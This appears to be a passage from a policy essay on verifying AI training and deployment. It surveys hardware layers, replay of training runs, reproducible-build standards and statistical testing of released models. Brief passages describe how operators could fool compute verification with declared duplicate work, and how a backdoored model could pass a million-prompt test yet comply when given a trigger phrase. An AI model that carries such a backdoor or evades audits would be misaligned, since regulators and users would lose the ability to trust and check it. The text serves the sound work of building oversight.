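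Inspectors can misjudge how an operator used its computing time even when the weights match bit for bit. A dishonest operator could declare a program that does every multiplication twice and discards one result, then do each multiplication only once, use the spare time for secret work and still produce exactly the declared weights. Inspectors therefore have to check the declared code for wasted work as well as compare bits.

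Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discuss this problem of duplicated operations as part of a broader plan. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use, combined with checks on declared work
- whistleblower programmes
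- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Re-execution belongs mainly to the third layer. Physically secured chips would check that the declared work is reproducible, and the sensors would help show that the declared work accounts for all the computing done. Each layer, once complete, is meant to verify compliance by itself, so an agreement could survive even if re-execution failed. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, since whistleblower programmes need no new technology.

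Baker and colleagues treat nondeterminism as an engineering problem and outline ways to control it when finished models generate answers. They still count it as an unsolved problem to detect code and data designed to fool a partial replay. Scher and Thiergart worry more about distributed training, better algorithms and classifying what chips are doing, and they do not include nondeterminism among their core difficulties. They call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

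One of their alternatives would avoid much of the need for replay. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow link would be fast enough to carry the text of questions and answers, but too slow for the gradients of a large training run spread over many groups.

Reinforcement learning is hard to fit into this scheme because it mixes training with text generation. A group of chips that only generates answers could still supply the data for a forbidden run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pretraining and say agreements may later have to focus on post-training or inference. Baker and colleagues define their scope as the use of thousands of chips for several months, which would include a reinforcement-learning run of that size.

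Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, and that agreements may have to cover secret military uses. Their proposal relies on special verification hardware in data centres and a mutually verified data centre for confidential computations, which could include replaying declared work. They judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

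### Verifying answers before training

More recent work suggests starting verification with finished models. In May 2026, the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' summary, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. It lists assurance of training as a direction for future research.

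That order makes sense because a developer benefits from detecting an insider who has tampered with a deployed model, whereas a replayable training run mostly benefits outsiders. Replaying an answer is also much easier than replaying training, since Cankaya needed little more than a log of batch sizes and a fixed software setup.

Verified answers would also make safety tests more useful, because users could confirm that a company serves the version that outside testers approved, even if nobody can say how the developer trained it.

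Some of the same tools would help with reinforcement learning. An auditor could confirm that a given set of weights produced the recorded answers, which is one part of each training step, but would still have to check the scores, the updates and the order of the batches separately.

The available methods have limits even for finished models. Confidential computing, which relies on trusted hardware, is typically unsuitable for models whose weights fill several terabytes of memory, according to the workshop summary. Also, a rival government may not trust the chip's maker.

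### A standard borrowed from software

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* argues for a much stronger requirement, modelled on reproducible builds in ordinary software. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets an identical program. Projects such as Debian, a free operating system, use reproducible builds to detect when a compromised build server has inserted malicious code that isn't in the source.

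*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* points out that existing standards for open AI do not ensure that others can reproduce a model's weights exactly. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires code, weights and enough information about the data to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The strictest tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework also requires the raw data, intermediate checkpoints and logs. Someone who retrained the model with all of these could still get different weights.

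Under the proposed standard, developers would disclose the exact training data, the code, the settings, the seed or initial weights, and the optimizer's state at every checkpoint. They would specify the hardware or supply software that removes its effects. Independent organisations would retrain models, or at least rerun them, and publish hashes of the results. A system that modifies itself would also need a signed log of every modification. The main requirements would apply to AI used in government procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine.

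Where exact repetition is infeasible, the standard lets a developer declare a numerical tolerance and a statistical test instead. This exception could undo much of the standard's benefit. Chang and colleagues' same-seed runs ended up so far apart that an honest rerun would fail a tight tolerance on the weights. It would pass a tolerance on the average loss, but so would a model with a hidden backdoor that leaves the average unchanged.

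Exact repetition requires extra training time and storage. Open-1B took five to seven times as long to train, and CertiSum, which adds less overhead, has been tested only on short runs. For a trillion-parameter model, the weights and the optimizer's two running averages take about 12 terabytes in FP32, so 1,000 checkpoints would fill 12 petabytes.

Disclosure may be the harder obstacle. Some developers collect text under copyright exceptions that do not let them redistribute it, and some of that text contains personal information. Publishing the weights lets anyone fine-tune the model, which can weaken its refusals even when the fine-tuning data are harmless. A secure facility could replay the run without publishing anything, but the public would have to trust the facility.

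According to the proposal, full reproducibility is unrealistic for trillion-parameter models at 2026 prices. It recommends starting with small, specialised models and letting outsiders rebuild only samples of larger runs. Because the compliance burden could favour large companies, it also suggests scaling the requirements to model size and sharing the verification infrastructure. This is a sensible start, but it leaves the models that frontier laws target with the weakest checks.

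### Testing the finished model instead

A regulator concerned mainly with how a released model behaves does not need to replay the training run. It can test the model many times, report the uncertainty and set a limit on the result, for example by requiring the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the rate of harmful compliance to stay below 2%. The developer can train with ordinary software and keep its data private. The regulator needs access to the model, enough compute to sample it repeatedly and some assurance that the tested version is the one in use.

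Statistical testing also works despite the variation between training runs, because each released model is tested separately. It is less practical for checking a claim that one training recipe makes models safer than another. That check would require several pretraining runs of each recipe, which no developer is likely to supply at frontier scale.

Testing can easily miss a backdoor. A model could refuse every request in a million-prompt test but comply with any request that contains a particular phrase. Replay wouldn't reveal the phrase either, but it would confirm which data the auditor has to search. Test results are at best indirect evidence for a claim such as "we trained on no data of this kind".

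Regulators can decide later which verification method to use, but developers have to keep records during the run. Hashes are convincing only if developers publish them during training, and a deleted checkpoint can't be recovered without repeating the training that produced it. Requiring developers to commit to the data and keep some checkpoints confidentially would cost them much less than requiring them to train deterministically. With ordinary, nondeterministic training, those records would support only approximate replays, but investigators could also start new runs from the checkpoints to test what caused a dangerous behaviour.
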